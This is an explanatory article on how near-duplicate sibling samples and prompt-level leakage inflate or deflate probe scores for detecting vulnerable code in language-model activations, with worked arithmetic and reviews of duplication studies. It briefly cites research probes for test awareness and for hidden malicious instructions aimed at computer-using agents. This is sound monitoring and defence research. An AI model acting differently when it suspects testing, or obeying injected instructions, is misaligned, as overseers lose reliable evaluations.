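# Near-duplicates and train–test splitting in datasets of model-sampled code

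## How datasets of sampled code are built, and why samples repeat

Language models regularly write code with security flaws. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave current models 250 ordinary coding requests, asked for secure production code, and listed the weaknesses to avoid. The models still produced detectably vulnerable programs 23% of the time on average. This raises the question of whether anything in a model's internal computation distinguishes a vulnerable program from a secure one as the model writes it.

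Researchers usually approach the question by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, on a language model's activations. The model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. The probe uses activations to predict a program's label, secure or vulnerable. If it predicts well on programs outside its training data, researchers infer that the activations carry information about security.

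That inference depends on the test programs being new. A model that answers one request twenty times may give almost the same program fifteen times. If some of those near-copies are in the training data and the rest are in the test set, a high score may reflect little more than their similarity.

### From coding prompt to probe

Sampled code consists of programs that a language model wrote in response to prompts, with several programs per prompt. Builders of a dataset of these programs start with a list of flaws. Most take their list from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software flaw. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text from a user ends up inside a database command and changes what the command does.

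Einstein and colleagues next built prompts to elicit the flaw without requesting it. For each CWE, they had a language model extend the catalogue's examples into realistic coding tasks that use the same library. A further pass removed any mention of attacks or vulnerabilities, and a keyword filter caught words from the CWE's title. They then ran the target model on each prompt and kept those that produced at least one flawed program.

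The builder now samples several answers to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt are called sibling samples, and they let the builder compare secure and vulnerable programs written for the same task. If the vulnerable programs all came from database tasks and the secure ones from string formatting, a probe could score well by detecting database code. For their dataset CODESEC-PAIRS, Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, drew ten answers per prompt and matched secure with vulnerable answers to the same prompt, so that the prompt's wording could not explain the difference between them.

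Here are two invented siblings, answers to a request for a Python function that looks up a user by name:

```python
def get_user(conn, name):
    cur = conn.cursor()
    cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")
    return cur.fetchone()

def find_user(db, username):
    # Look up a user by name
    cursor = db.cursor()
    cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{username}'")
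    return cursor.fetchone()
```

Both paste the name straight into the query, so both are open to SQL injection. They are also near-duplicates, meaning they differ only in details such as layout, comments, names or a few tokens. A third sibling might pass the name to the database as a separate parameter, which would make it secure, but it would still look very much like the other two.

Labels come from a static analyser or from tests. A static analyser checks code for patterns that match known flaws, without running it. Yan and Yao used CodeQL, and Einstein and colleagues used Semgrep. Analysers take little effort to run, but they miss some flaws, and an analyser that mislabels one program will generally mislabel its near-copies in the same way. They also pass code that avoids a flaw only because it doesn't perform the task. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations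 Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, therefore used CWEval, a benchmark in which every task has one test for function and another for security.

How activations are recorded matters a good deal for repetition. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Yan and Yao's main experiments, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, far more than a small probe can use. Yan and Yao averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens of the answer, so near-duplicate answers will usually have similar averages. Sternfeld and colleagues took a single activation, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Siblings would be useless in this design because they share a prompt and therefore the same activation. To get variety, the team instead altered the prompts, sometimes by one character, and took the answers to the altered versions.

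For an activation *a*, a linear probe computes a score *w·a + b*, where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that vulnerable snippets tend to score higher than secure ones. The usual measure of its performance is the AUC, the share of all possible pairs of one vulnerable and one secure snippet in which the vulnerable one scores higher. Three vulnerable and four secure snippets make twelve pairs, and nine correct ones give an AUC of 0.75. Chance is 0.5. Sternfeld and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.753 for flaws where the model leaves out a check on its input, and 0.674 for flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak hash function.

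A probe's test AUC describes its future performance only if the test snippets resemble the training snippets about as much as future code would. Leakage is information about test snippets that the probe gets from its training data and would not have for new code. Near-duplicate siblings are an obvious source of leakage, so it matters how common they are.

### Why a model repeats itself

A model writes a program one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one. Temperature, written *T*, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) gives the standard rule, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that the total is one:

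p′(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T), summed over all tokens v.

If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, temperature 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01, and temperature 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so all samples from the same prompt should be identical. In practice they nearly are. Sternfeld and colleagues generated three answers per task at temperature 0, and the test results disagreed in only 2 of 324 cases, which they attributed to rounding differences on the graphics processor.

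Top-p sampling, a separate control, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest, and draws from that set. When *p* is 0.95, any token with a probability of 0.95 or more is always chosen.

A simple calculation shows why models so often repeat short, conventional functions. Suppose a function is 40 tokens long, and at each token the model assigns probability 0.99 to the conventional choice and 0.01 to a single alternative. At temperature 1, the model writes exactly the conventional function with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so about 13 of 20 samples from the same prompt would be identical. For a 400-token program with the same token probabilities, the probability falls below 2%. For the 40-token function, it rises above 99% at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 2% at temperature 2. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1, every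 sample is the conventional function.

Real code is less uniform than this. Brackets, keywords and standard library calls are nearly forced, while variable names, comments and the decision to add error handling are more open. Siblings tend to differ in these more open places, so they are near-duplicates more often than exact copies. Similarity also depends on the task. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) compared model-written repairs of small programs with the correct versions. At temperature 1, similarity fell sharply overall but stayed high for textbook exercises such as flattening a nested list or computing Pascal's triangle. The paper measured similarity to a reference program, not between siblings, but answers that are all very close to one reference must also be close to each other.

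Training can further narrow the range of programs a model writes. Many coding models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests but not finding different solutions. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, compared models before and after such training on 2,745 combinations of model and prompt. Diversity among samples fell in 57% of combinations and rose in 36%, though the average drop was modest. When the reward instead depended on at least one success in a group of samples, diversity rose in 67% of comparisons. Two models of the same size can therefore differ a good deal in how much they repeat.

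### How much samples repeat

The ideal figure would be the share of distinct programs among repeated samples. The nearest recent measurement again comes from Le Bronnec and colleagues, who drew 200 samples per prompt and used JPlag to compare them. JPlag is a plagiarism detector for source code that largely ignores renamed variables, comments and layout. They linked any two programs whose similarity exceeded 0.7 and treated each connected group as a cluster of near-duplicates. They then computed an effective number of clusters, exp(−Σ *p* log *p*), where *p* is the share of samples in each cluster. Four clusters of equal size give a value of 4, while one cluster of 185 programs plus 15 programs linked to no others gives about 1.6, because each unlinked program adds little.

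After training that rewarded only correctness, the effective number for three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 2.55 to 22.27, depending on the model and the benchmark. That is about 1% to 11% of 200 samples.

These percentages call for caution because a chain of small differences can link quite dissimilar programs into one cluster, which lowers the cluster count. The benchmarks were also general Python programming exercises unrelated to security. The short exercises in the MBPP benchmark gave more clusters than the longer competition problems, contrary to what we would expect from the argument about short tasks. This may be partly because changing a few tokens alters a large share of a short program, enough to take its similarity below the threshold. For the two Qwen3 models, the simpler measure of average similarity between siblings is higher on MBPP, as expected.

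Raising the temperature reduces exact copies more than it reduces the similarity that JPlag measures. For the smallest of the three models on MBPP, Le Bronnec and colleagues found an average similarity between siblings of 0.70 at temperature 1, 0.64 at 1.5 and 0.58 at 2. In the 40-token example, going from 1 to 2 almost eliminated exact copies. These results are compatible because much of what temperature changes is names and phrasing, which JPlag ignores. A builder who counts only exact copies at a high temperature will therefore overestimate how varied the samples are.

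A coarser measure, the number of different algorithms, gives a similar result. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 competition problems and estimated the effective number of different algorithms among them. The most varied model reached 4.84, while human solutions reached 14.27 from about half as many programs per problem. In a smaller comparison of three models, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the effective number by roughly one, and raising it further to 1.2 added another half.

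Sampling at high temperatures also yields less usable data. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, by Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), the number of valid programs for one of the three tasks fell from 3,723 at temperature 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. Jangra and Muresan got much more variety by repeatedly asking a model for a valid solution unlike its earlier ones. This method is a problem for probing if the earlier answers are part of the prompt, because the samples then have different prompts and their activations differ for reasons unrelated to security.

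### Fixed sets of vulnerable functions

Some probes use functions that people wrote and later repaired, which is an older practice than sampling code from a model. A well-known example is the dataset that Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev released in 2023 with SVEN, their method for steering code models towards secure or insecure output. It holds roughly 800 pairs of functions in Python, C and C++, covering nine CWEs. Each pair shows a function before and after a security fix, taken from commits (recorded changes) in public repositories. With a fixed dataset like this, the model reads the code instead of writing it. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes probes on supplied code of this general kind, with activations recorded as the model processes a snippet that may follow a few labelled examples.

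Fixed sets also contain repeats, but for different reasons. One commit may repair the same mistake in five similar functions. Projects copy files from each other, and functions from one repository share naming habits and helper routines. The two halves of a pair are near-duplicates by design but carry opposite labels, so resemblance alone does not reveal the label. Sampled near-duplicates, like the two lookup functions above, usually share a label, so one function's label can be inferred from the other's. Repeats cluster by repository or commit in a fixed set and by prompt in a sampled one. A builder who wants more sampled data can always draw again from the same prompts, but much of the new code will repeat what the set already contains.

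### A worked example

The later arithmetic uses an invented dataset as an example. It covers six CWEs: SQL injection, operating-system command injection, path traversal, cross-site scripting, unsafe deserialisation and weak cryptography. Each CWE has ten tasks, and each task is requested once in Python and once in JavaScript, which makes 120 prompts. The model generates 20 responses to each prompt. Any results given for this dataset are illustrative.

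| Unit | How many | Snippets in each |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 2 | 1,200 |
| CWE | 6 | 400 |
| Task | 60 | 40 |
| Prompt | 120 | 20 |

The total is 2,400 snippets. Every snippet has 19 siblings, and another 20 snippets solve the same task in the other language.

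## How a random split inflates a probe's score

The simplest way to test a probe on the 2,400 snippets of the worked example is a random split, which assigns each snippet to training with probability 0.8 and to the test set otherwise, whatever its prompt. A probe can then score well without detecting insecurity, in two ways. In the copy leak, a test snippet has a near-duplicate in training, and the probe gives both the same label. In the prompt leak, the probe detects which prompt a snippet answers and predicts that prompt's usual label. Removing duplicates does not stop the prompt leak, because it can happen even when all 20 answers to a prompt are quite different programs.

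### The copy leak

Each of a test snippet's 19 siblings has a 0.8 probability of being in the training set. On average, 15.2 of them are, and the chance that none are is 0.2¹⁹, about 5 in 100 trillion.

A sibling is not always a near-duplicate. If a snippet has *k* near-duplicates and a random 80% of the data is used for training, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2^k, which is 0.80 for one, 0.96 for two and 0.992 for three. A larger training share raises this chance. In tenfold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, a snippet's only near-duplicate is in the training set nine times out of ten.

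How much this raises the score depends on how hard the task is without it. Let *d* be the share of test snippets with a near-duplicate in training, *c* the probe's accuracy on those, and *g* its accuracy on the rest:

accuracy = d·c + (1 − d)·g

Suppose a fraction *d* = 0.7 of the test samples have near-duplicates in the training set, and the probe's accuracy is *c* = 0.95 on those samples and *g* = 0.60 on new code. The reported accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845, which exceeds the accuracy on new code by *d*(*c* − *g*) = 0.245. This inflation approaches zero as *g* approaches *c*.

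In one published case, duplicates barely raised a classifier's score. Mehta (2026), in *PRISM*, examined the released data and code of a probe for test awareness, meaning signs in a model's reasoning that it suspects it is being tested. Of the 685 positive examples in the test set, 194 also appeared word for word in the training set. Yet a classifier that saw only the words of the examples scored 96.5% on that split, and still scored 96.0% after Mehta removed the duplicates and kept related prompts on the same side of the split. The duplicates added little because the words alone were enough to classify most examples correctly.

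Security looks much harder to probe for than that, which leaves more room for a random split to inflate the score. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on versions of human-written C functions from before and after a security fix, and kept both versions of each function on the same side of the split. The AUC for distinguishing vulnerable from secure versions peaked at 0.648.

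A static analyser tends to repeat its mistakes on near-duplicates, so a random split also puts some of the same wrong labels in both the training and test sets. A probe that has memorised one of these labels is scored as correct when it repeats it. The test score then looks like agreement with an independent check, even though the training and test labels contain the same error.

### The prompt leak

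Suppose now that no two siblings resemble each other at all. Let *p* be the share of a prompt's samples that are vulnerable, and consider a rule that knows *p* for every prompt and nothing whatever about the code. Its best guess for any snippet is the prompt's majority label, which is correct with probability max(p, 1 − p). Averaged over prompts, where E stands for the average, its accuracy is

accuracy = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

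If *p* is uniform between 0 and 1, the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* is uniform between 0.5 and 1, so the accuracy averages 0.75.

To compute the AUC, we have the rule score each snippet by its prompt's *p*. If we draw one snippet from each of two random prompts, with vulnerable shares p₁ and p₂, the first is vulnerable and the second secure with probability p₁(1 − p₂). This happens in a quarter of all draws if the average share is one half. The AUC is the fraction of those draws in which p₁ > p₂, so it equals the average of p₁(1 − p₂) over all draws, counting it as zero unless p₁ > p₂, divided by 1/4.

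That average has two parts. The part from p₁ alone is half of E[max(p₁, p₂)], because either prompt is equally likely to have the larger share. The part from the product p₁p₂ is half of its overall average, 1/4, and so comes to 1/8. Hence

AUC = 4 × (½E[max(p₁, p₂)] − 1/8) = 2(E[max(p₁, p₂)] − 1/4)

The larger of two numbers is their mean plus half their difference, so the same result can be written as AUC = ½ + E|p₁ − p₂|. The rule's AUC exceeds chance by the average difference between two prompts' vulnerability rates. If the rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, they differ by a third on average, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

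Assuming uniform shares probably understates the inflation in real data. A model that writes a short function in nearly the same way each time will make nearly the same security choice, so many prompts will have shares close to 0 or 1. The arcsine distribution has this shape. Its density is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), and about 41% of prompts have a share below 0.1 or above 0.9, against 20% under the uniform distribution. One can sample from it by drawing φ uniformly between 0 and π and setting p = (1 − cos φ)/2. The average distance of p from one half is 1/π, so the accuracy is ½ + 1/π, about 0.82. The average gap between two prompts is 4/π², which gives an AUC of about 0.91.

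| How *p* varies between prompts | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One half for every prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Arcsine | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0 for half the prompts, 1 for the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures rest on the assumptions that prompts contribute equal numbers of snippets, that the average share is one half, and that there are enough prompts for nearly all the pairs behind the AUC to come from two different ones. The rule also uses the exact value of each *p*, whereas a probe has only the labels of the training siblings. If *p* is uniform and the rule has to estimate it from 16 labelled siblings, its accuracy is still about 0.74 and its AUC about 0.81.

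When the classes are unequal, the AUC becomes ½ + E|p₁ − p₂| / (4m(1 − m)), where *m* is the average share of vulnerable samples. Suppose half the prompts never produce vulnerable code and the other half do so 40% of the time, so that *m* is 0.2. The majority label is "secure" for every prompt, so the rule's accuracy is 0.80, the same as labeling everything secure. Its AUC is 0.81, all of it due to the leak, but comparing accuracy with the majority-class baseline would not reveal the leak.

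### Why a linear probe can recognise prompts

In high dimensions, a linear probe can easily implement the prompt rule as a lookup table. Suppose we average the activations of each prompt's snippets in the example and choose a score for each of the 120 averages. A probe that gives those scores must satisfy 120 linear equations. With activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters (its weights and a constant), so there are infinitely many solutions unless the averages happen to have a special linear relationship. A new sibling's activation is its prompt's average plus a deviation, so its score is the chosen score plus the effect of that deviation. If siblings lie close together compared with the distance between prompts, the lookup also works on snippets that weren't in the training set.

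The same count applies to the copy leak. The training set holds about 1,920 snippets, fewer than 4,097, so a linear probe can usually fit any labels for them, even meaningless ones. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates this with a probe for malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. The probe took 107,520 numbers per example as input. Trained on randomly shuffled labels, it separated its training examples perfectly (AUC 1.000) but scored 0.492 on the test set's true labels.

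A result like 0.492 with shuffled labels doesn't prove that the split is clean. Shuffling labels snippet by snippet destroys the agreement between siblings, so memorised labels don't help on the test set, however many siblings are split between training and test. With the true labels, siblings tend to agree, so memorising a training snippet's label helps the probe classify its siblings in the test set.

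We can see both leaks in the form of the trained probe. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, normally includes a penalty on large squared weights. Under that penalty the weight vector is a sum of the training activations, each multiplied by a coefficient, positive for vulnerable snippets and negative for secure ones. The score of a new activation *a* is therefore

score(a) = b + Σ cᵢ (aᵢ·a)

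where aᵢ is the *i*th training activation, cᵢ its coefficient, and aᵢ·a a product that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Each training snippet in effect votes for its own label, with more weight the more it resembles the new one. After the usual centring of the data, a near-duplicate has one of the largest votes. Other siblings have smaller ones, but there are about 15 of them.

Researchers often compress the activations before training, which limits memorisation but does not prevent it. Melo and colleagues kept 50 components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A probe with 51 parameters cannot give 120 prompts arbitrary scores. But in sampled code, the directions of greatest variation are likely to be the ones that distinguish tasks, which is the information a probe needs to score code by its prompt. Their results suggest this too. On one of their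 datasets, probes that distinguished two types of weakness had a median AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.648 for probes that distinguished vulnerable from secure code. It seems easier to tell from activations what code does than whether it is safe, and a probe trained on a leaky split can use the easier information.

### Where the activation is read

At the last token of the prompt, all 20 siblings share one activation, so a random split puts the same input in both the training and test sets. Some copies are labeled vulnerable and others secure, and no probe can tell them apart. The best possible score for each is the prompt's own rate *p*. Since the probe can only score by prompt, as the prompt rule does, a test AUC near 0.83 would require no representation of security if the rates were uniformly distributed across prompts. An AUC computed only between siblings would be exactly 0.5, because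 every comparison is a tie.

One remedy is to keep a single sample per prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) did this for 444 programming tasks to keep attempts at the same problem from crossing the split. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length. So a probe can learn something about unseen prompts, presumably in part how difficult they are. But 0.881 also lies between the 0.83 and 0.91 that the prompt rule gets from siblings, so the AUC alone doesn't show whether a probe works on unseen prompts or relies on siblings in the training set.

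The altered prompts that Sternfeld and colleagues used leave a milder version of the problem. The team made 18 alterations for each token in prompts averaging 100 to 146 tokens, or roughly 1,800 to 2,600 versions of a prompt. They then held out 20% of the data for each combination of model, language and CWE, so a test prompt could differ from many training prompts by one word or even one letter. Close neighbours often have different labels, because at most token positions only a few of the 18 alterations changed the security of the answer, so the labels do not necessarily leak freely. Still, the team's AUCs measure predictions about a new typo in a familiar request, not how the probes would do on a request for something else.

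Reading the activation a little later may not help, because answers to the same prompt often begin the same way. In the language models discussed here, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so siblings have identical activations until the first token at which they differ. Mehta encountered this in a study that ran each request 10 times to test whether models comply more when told that someone is monitoring them. At the first token of the answer, all 10 runs had the same activation in 86 of 150 groups for Llama-3.1-8B and in 51 for Qwen3-32B. Averaging over the first five tokens reduced these counts to 6 and 16. Code may well require averaging over more tokens, since many answers begin with the same import lines and a function header that the prompt dictates.

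Averaging over the whole answer, as Yan and Yao did, gives each distinct program its own vector, but it doesn't prevent the prompt leak. Every token of the answer depends on the prompt before it, and answers to the same prompt also share their subject, library calls and vocabulary.

### What pairing changes

A builder can remove the prompt leak by building the dataset from pairs, each with one vulnerable and one secure answer to the same prompt, and keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split. Each prompt then contributes equal numbers of the two labels, so its share *p* is one half and the prompt rule does no better than chance.

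Pairing programs can make leakage from copies much worse. Suppose a prompt yields 4 vulnerable and 6 secure programs, all different, and the builder forms every possible vulnerable–secure pair. The 10 programs become 24 pairs, or 48 rows, with each vulnerable program in 6 pairs and each secure one in 4. If the builder then splits the pairs at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, most programs in the test set also appear in training. The vulnerable program in a test pair belongs to 5 other pairs, so the probability that at least one of them is in training is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997. The secure program belongs to 3 others, so its probability is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992.

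Only the combination of programs is new in such a test pair, and this is irrelevant because the probe scores each program separately. In more than 99% of test pairs, both programs already appear in the training set with their labels. Before pairing, exact repeats arose only when the model wrote the same program twice. The builder now creates repeats by putting the same program in more than one pair, and removing duplicate programs *before* forming the pairs does not prevent this.

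CODESEC-PAIRS shows how such a dataset is made. Yan and Yao paired programs generated from the same prompt, producing 4,260 pairs. For each CWE, they trained probes on 80% of the pairs and validated them on the remaining 20%. Their layer-level probes reached 71 to 87% accuracy. They removed duplicate generations, but if some programs remained in several pairs and the pairs were split at random, the calculation above would apply to those programs, and the accuracies would partly measure memorisation. Since the accuracies are well below 100%, either reuse was limited or the probes did not memorise thoroughly, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

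Using each program in only one pair avoids the exact repeats but leaves less data. The prompt above would give 4 pairs instead of 24, and near-duplicates among those 4 can still end up on both sides of the split.

### When copies lower the score

Near-duplicates split between the training and test sets raise a probe's score when they share a label. Security datasets also contain near-duplicates with opposite labels, such as a vulnerable lookup function and its secure version. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the training snippet strongly biases the probe toward the wrong label for the test snippet.

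Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, measured the effect of a random split outside code. Each example in the training data had two versions. In one, the passage accompanying a question agreed with the expected answer, and in the other, a different name was swapped into the passage. A probe had to tell which version the model was reading. When Yen split the rows at random, accuracy at the eighth layer was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both versions of each example on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56, and the probe then reached about 0.88 at the best layer. Comparing layers on the random split would therefore rank them partly by how badly the copies misled the probe, so Yen rejects accuracy on a leaky split as a way to choose a layer.

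*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a model's activations show which of two replies a person had preferred, and found that leakage raised some probe scores and lowered others. An earlier version of the paper had reported 21.75% accuracy for a probe that labelled each reply separately. The two replies in a pair share the whole preceding conversation but have opposite labels, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. If the probe did no better than guessing on the other 26%, it was right on only about one in eight of the replies whose partner was in training. When the data was split so that both replies in a pair stayed together, the probe scored 54.9%.

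The other probe read the difference between the two activations and had a reported accuracy of 84.5%. Each pair had supplied two rows, the difference and its exact negative, with opposite labels, and the split had separated many of them. The opposite labels did not hurt this probe because it had no constant term. Reversing an input reversed its score, so if it had fitted one row of a pair in training, it also got the other row right in the test. Accuracy was 61.5% after the data were split by pair and a separate error in cutting long texts was corrected. The earlier version had used the gap between the two probes as its main evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, and Kirin has withdrawn that evidence. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a companion paper on predicting correct answers, reports the same fault in its own earlier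 versions, where siblings of test rows were in the training set and inflated the results.

Balancing the labels can produce a below-chance score even without close copies. Suppose a builder keeps 10 vulnerable and 10 secure answers per prompt, then tests on one snippet at a time while training on all the others. The training set then has 9 answers to that prompt with the test snippet's label and 10 with the opposite label, so the prompt's majority label in training is wrong every time. A balanced pair therefore has to stay together in the split, as Melo and colleagues arranged for their C functions.

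A random-split score is therefore not a safe upper limit on the probe's score on new prompts. Sampled code usually contains more same-label copies than opposite-label ones, so the random-split score is more likely to be too high than too low. But it may be too low in a dataset with many small security fixes, and if the two effects roughly cancel, it will look normal but still be wrong.

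## What duplication has been measured to do in code datasets

We can work out how copies distort a score with arithmetic, but we need experiments to measure how large the distortion is in real data. Most experiments so far have used human-written code, and they usually involved training a whole model, whereas a probe study trains only a small classifier.

Allamanis (2018) began this line of work with *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*. Lopes and colleagues had found a large amount of near-duplicate code on GitHub, and Allamanis asked how it affected published results. He sorted duplicates by where they fall after a split. Duplicates within the training set give some examples too much weight in training, and duplicates within the test set make some examples count several times in the score. Cross-set duplicates, which have a copy in each set, are the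 most serious because the model can score well on them from memory.

He then searched ten public corpora for near-duplicates by comparing the names and literal values in each file. The share of surplus files, those left over after keeping one from each group, ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%, even though the builders of these corpora had already tried to remove exact copies. The highest figure came from Concode, a collection of single Java methods. In the worked example, 60% of the snippets would be surplus if the 20 answers to each prompt fell into 8 groups of near-duplicates.

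Allamanis estimated that 77.8% of Concode's test items would have a copy in training after a random 60:40 split. For Java-Large, a corpus of whole files, the figure was 24.1%, but it fell to 8.9% when the split kept each project's files together. Splitting by project therefore removed most of the copies shared between training and test without any duplicate detection, but it left those copied from one project to another.

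To measure the effect on scores, Allamanis trained a small neural network to predict the next token of JavaScript code. He left the duplicates in the training set and tested the network on two versions of the test set, with and without the files that had copies in training. Accuracy was 55.1% with those files and 49.1% without them. On identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, it fell from 17.7% to 8.6% when the files were removed. Brackets and keywords are fairly predictable in any file, but an unusual name is hard to guess unless a copy of the file was in the training set.

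The effect also varied between tools. JsNice, which guesses variable names, fell from 55.0% accuracy to 34.4% without the copies shared between the training and test sets. For code2vec, which guesses a method's name from its body, the F1 score fell from 51.0% to 44.7%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases the model finds.) The two corpora had nearly the same share of surplus files, about 20%, so that share alone is a poor predictor of how much duplication inflates a score.

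Allamanis also enlarged the network's internal vectors and found that the gap between the two test scores widened. He concluded that duplicates favour larger models in comparisons, because larger models can memorise more. The same problem could affect a comparison between a linear probe and a larger probe, or between language models whose activations have different lengths.

Duplicates do not always invalidate a test, however. Allamanis gives the example of JsNice working on files that bundle common libraries, where recognising familiar code is part of the task. Similarly, a probe might monitor a model that repeatedly answers the same few requests. A random split could then give a fair estimate of how well the monitor will work, though it would still give little evidence about whether the model represents insecurity in general.

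### Vulnerability datasets

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, applied Allamanis's detector to four collections of C and C++ functions. They counted two functions as duplicates only if their labels matched, because a vulnerable function and its repaired version may differ by a single line. They trained LineVul, a vulnerability detector built on the language model CodeBERT, on five random splits of each dataset and compared its test scores with and without cross-set duplicates. Their overall measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing.

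| Dataset | Source of labels | Functions with a same-label duplicate | MCC with duplicates | MCC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Public vulnerability records | 17.0% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | Developers' security fixes | 10.1% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| D2A | Static analyser | 97.9% | 0.774 | 0.141 |
| Juliet | Artificial test programs | 83.7% | 0.909 | 0.814 |

D2A has an average of 57 duplicates per distinct function because its builders recorded a function once for every line that the analyser flagged. LineVul found 63% of the vulnerable functions when the test set included these duplicates, and 5% when it didn't. Someone building a dataset of sampled code could make the same mistake by storing a separate row for each analyser warning about a program.

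In the other three datasets, a larger share of duplicates didn't always come with a larger drop in score. Juliet has about eight times Devign's share of duplicates, but LineVul lost 10% of its score on Juliet and 14% on Devign. This is consistent with the formula in the previous section, because Juliet's programs follow fixed patterns and LineVul did well even on the ones without copies.

LineVul's precision on Big-Vul was 92% and its recall 76% with or without the duplicates, probably for the same reason. But a score that holds up after deduplication may still not carry over to other data. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained another model, UniXcoder, on Big-Vul. It scored 0.776 on held-out Big-Vul functions and 0.519 on BenchVul, a hand-checked test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions. BenchVul has a different mix of weaknesses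 and includes some generated code, so it may be a harder test, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, the model seems to have relied on features of Big-Vul that deduplication would not remove.

Croft and colleagues also looked for exact copies with opposite labels, which can lower a score. In D2A, 47% of functions had such a copy, and LineVul learned nothing useful (an MCC of 0) until the team removed these copies, so they had to do this before they could measure the effect of same-label duplicates. In Juliet, removing the contradictory copies from both training and test raised the MCC from 0.910 to 0.999, while removing same-label duplicates had lowered it to 0.814.

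Duplicate rates for the same dataset can differ widely between studies because the studies count different things. Croft and colleagues counted 17% of Big-Vul as duplicates, while Li and colleagues removed 94% of it. Li's team treated every entry as a pair, a function before and after a fix, and discarded pairs whose two versions were identical after stripping whitespace. Most of Big-Vul's non-vulnerable examples are functions that the fix did not change, which presumably explains nearly all of the discarded pairs. These pairs are useless as examples of a repair, but they don't necessarily duplicate anything in the training set.

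Across seven public datasets, the same procedure reduced 304,726 pairs to 100,745. In CVEfixes, 54% of pairs were repeats of other pairs. Li and colleagues also found that 69.8% of the vulnerabilities in PrimeVul appear in DiverseVul. Anyone who trains a probe on DiverseVul and uses PrimeVul as an independent test would mostly be testing it on code from its training data.

Overlap of this kind caused the largest fall in measured performance in the vulnerability literature outside D2A. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) repeated experiments with VulRepair, a model that writes fixes for vulnerable functions. Its dataset merged Big-Vul with CVEfixes, which share many functions. After Yadav and Wilson removed duplicates within the training set and within the test set, 796 of the 1,615 remaining test items also appeared in the training set. They counted a fix as correct only if it exactly matched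 the human-written fix, and averaged each result over six training runs.

On the original data, VulRepair got 40.4% of fixes right. Removing the shared items from the test set reduced this to 13.2%, and removing them from the training set instead reduced it to 8.9%. Three other models' scores fell by similar proportions. Yadav and Wilson attribute the difference between the two reduced scores to the amount of training data, which was 5,183 examples in the first case and 4,387 in the second. The test sets also differed, with 819 items in the first case and 1,615 in the second, so the amount of training data may not be the whole explanation.

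These figures give a rough estimate of how well VulRepair did on the items it had seen. About 49% of test items had a copy in training. If the model's accuracy on the rest was 0.13, its accuracy on the copies must have been about 0.68 to give 0.40 overall:

0.49 × 0.68 + 0.51 × 0.13 ≈ 0.40

The estimate is approximate because the 40.4% and 13.2% come from separately trained models. Memorization can also raise accuracy far more when a model must write an exact fix than when it chooses between two labels, where guessing is right half the time on balanced data. We should therefore not expect a probe's accuracy to fall by two-thirds.

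Yadav and Wilson searched only for exact matches, so near-duplicates may have inflated even the reduced scores. Their first search also missed some exact copies, because each function carried a tag with its CWE number and the merged datasets sometimes gave the same function different numbers. Ignoring the tag raised the count of shared items from 796 to 923. A table of sampled code usually stores a prompt identifier and a label next to each program, so a search that compares whole rows will miss copies whose identifiers or labels differ.

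### Controlled comparisons from 2026

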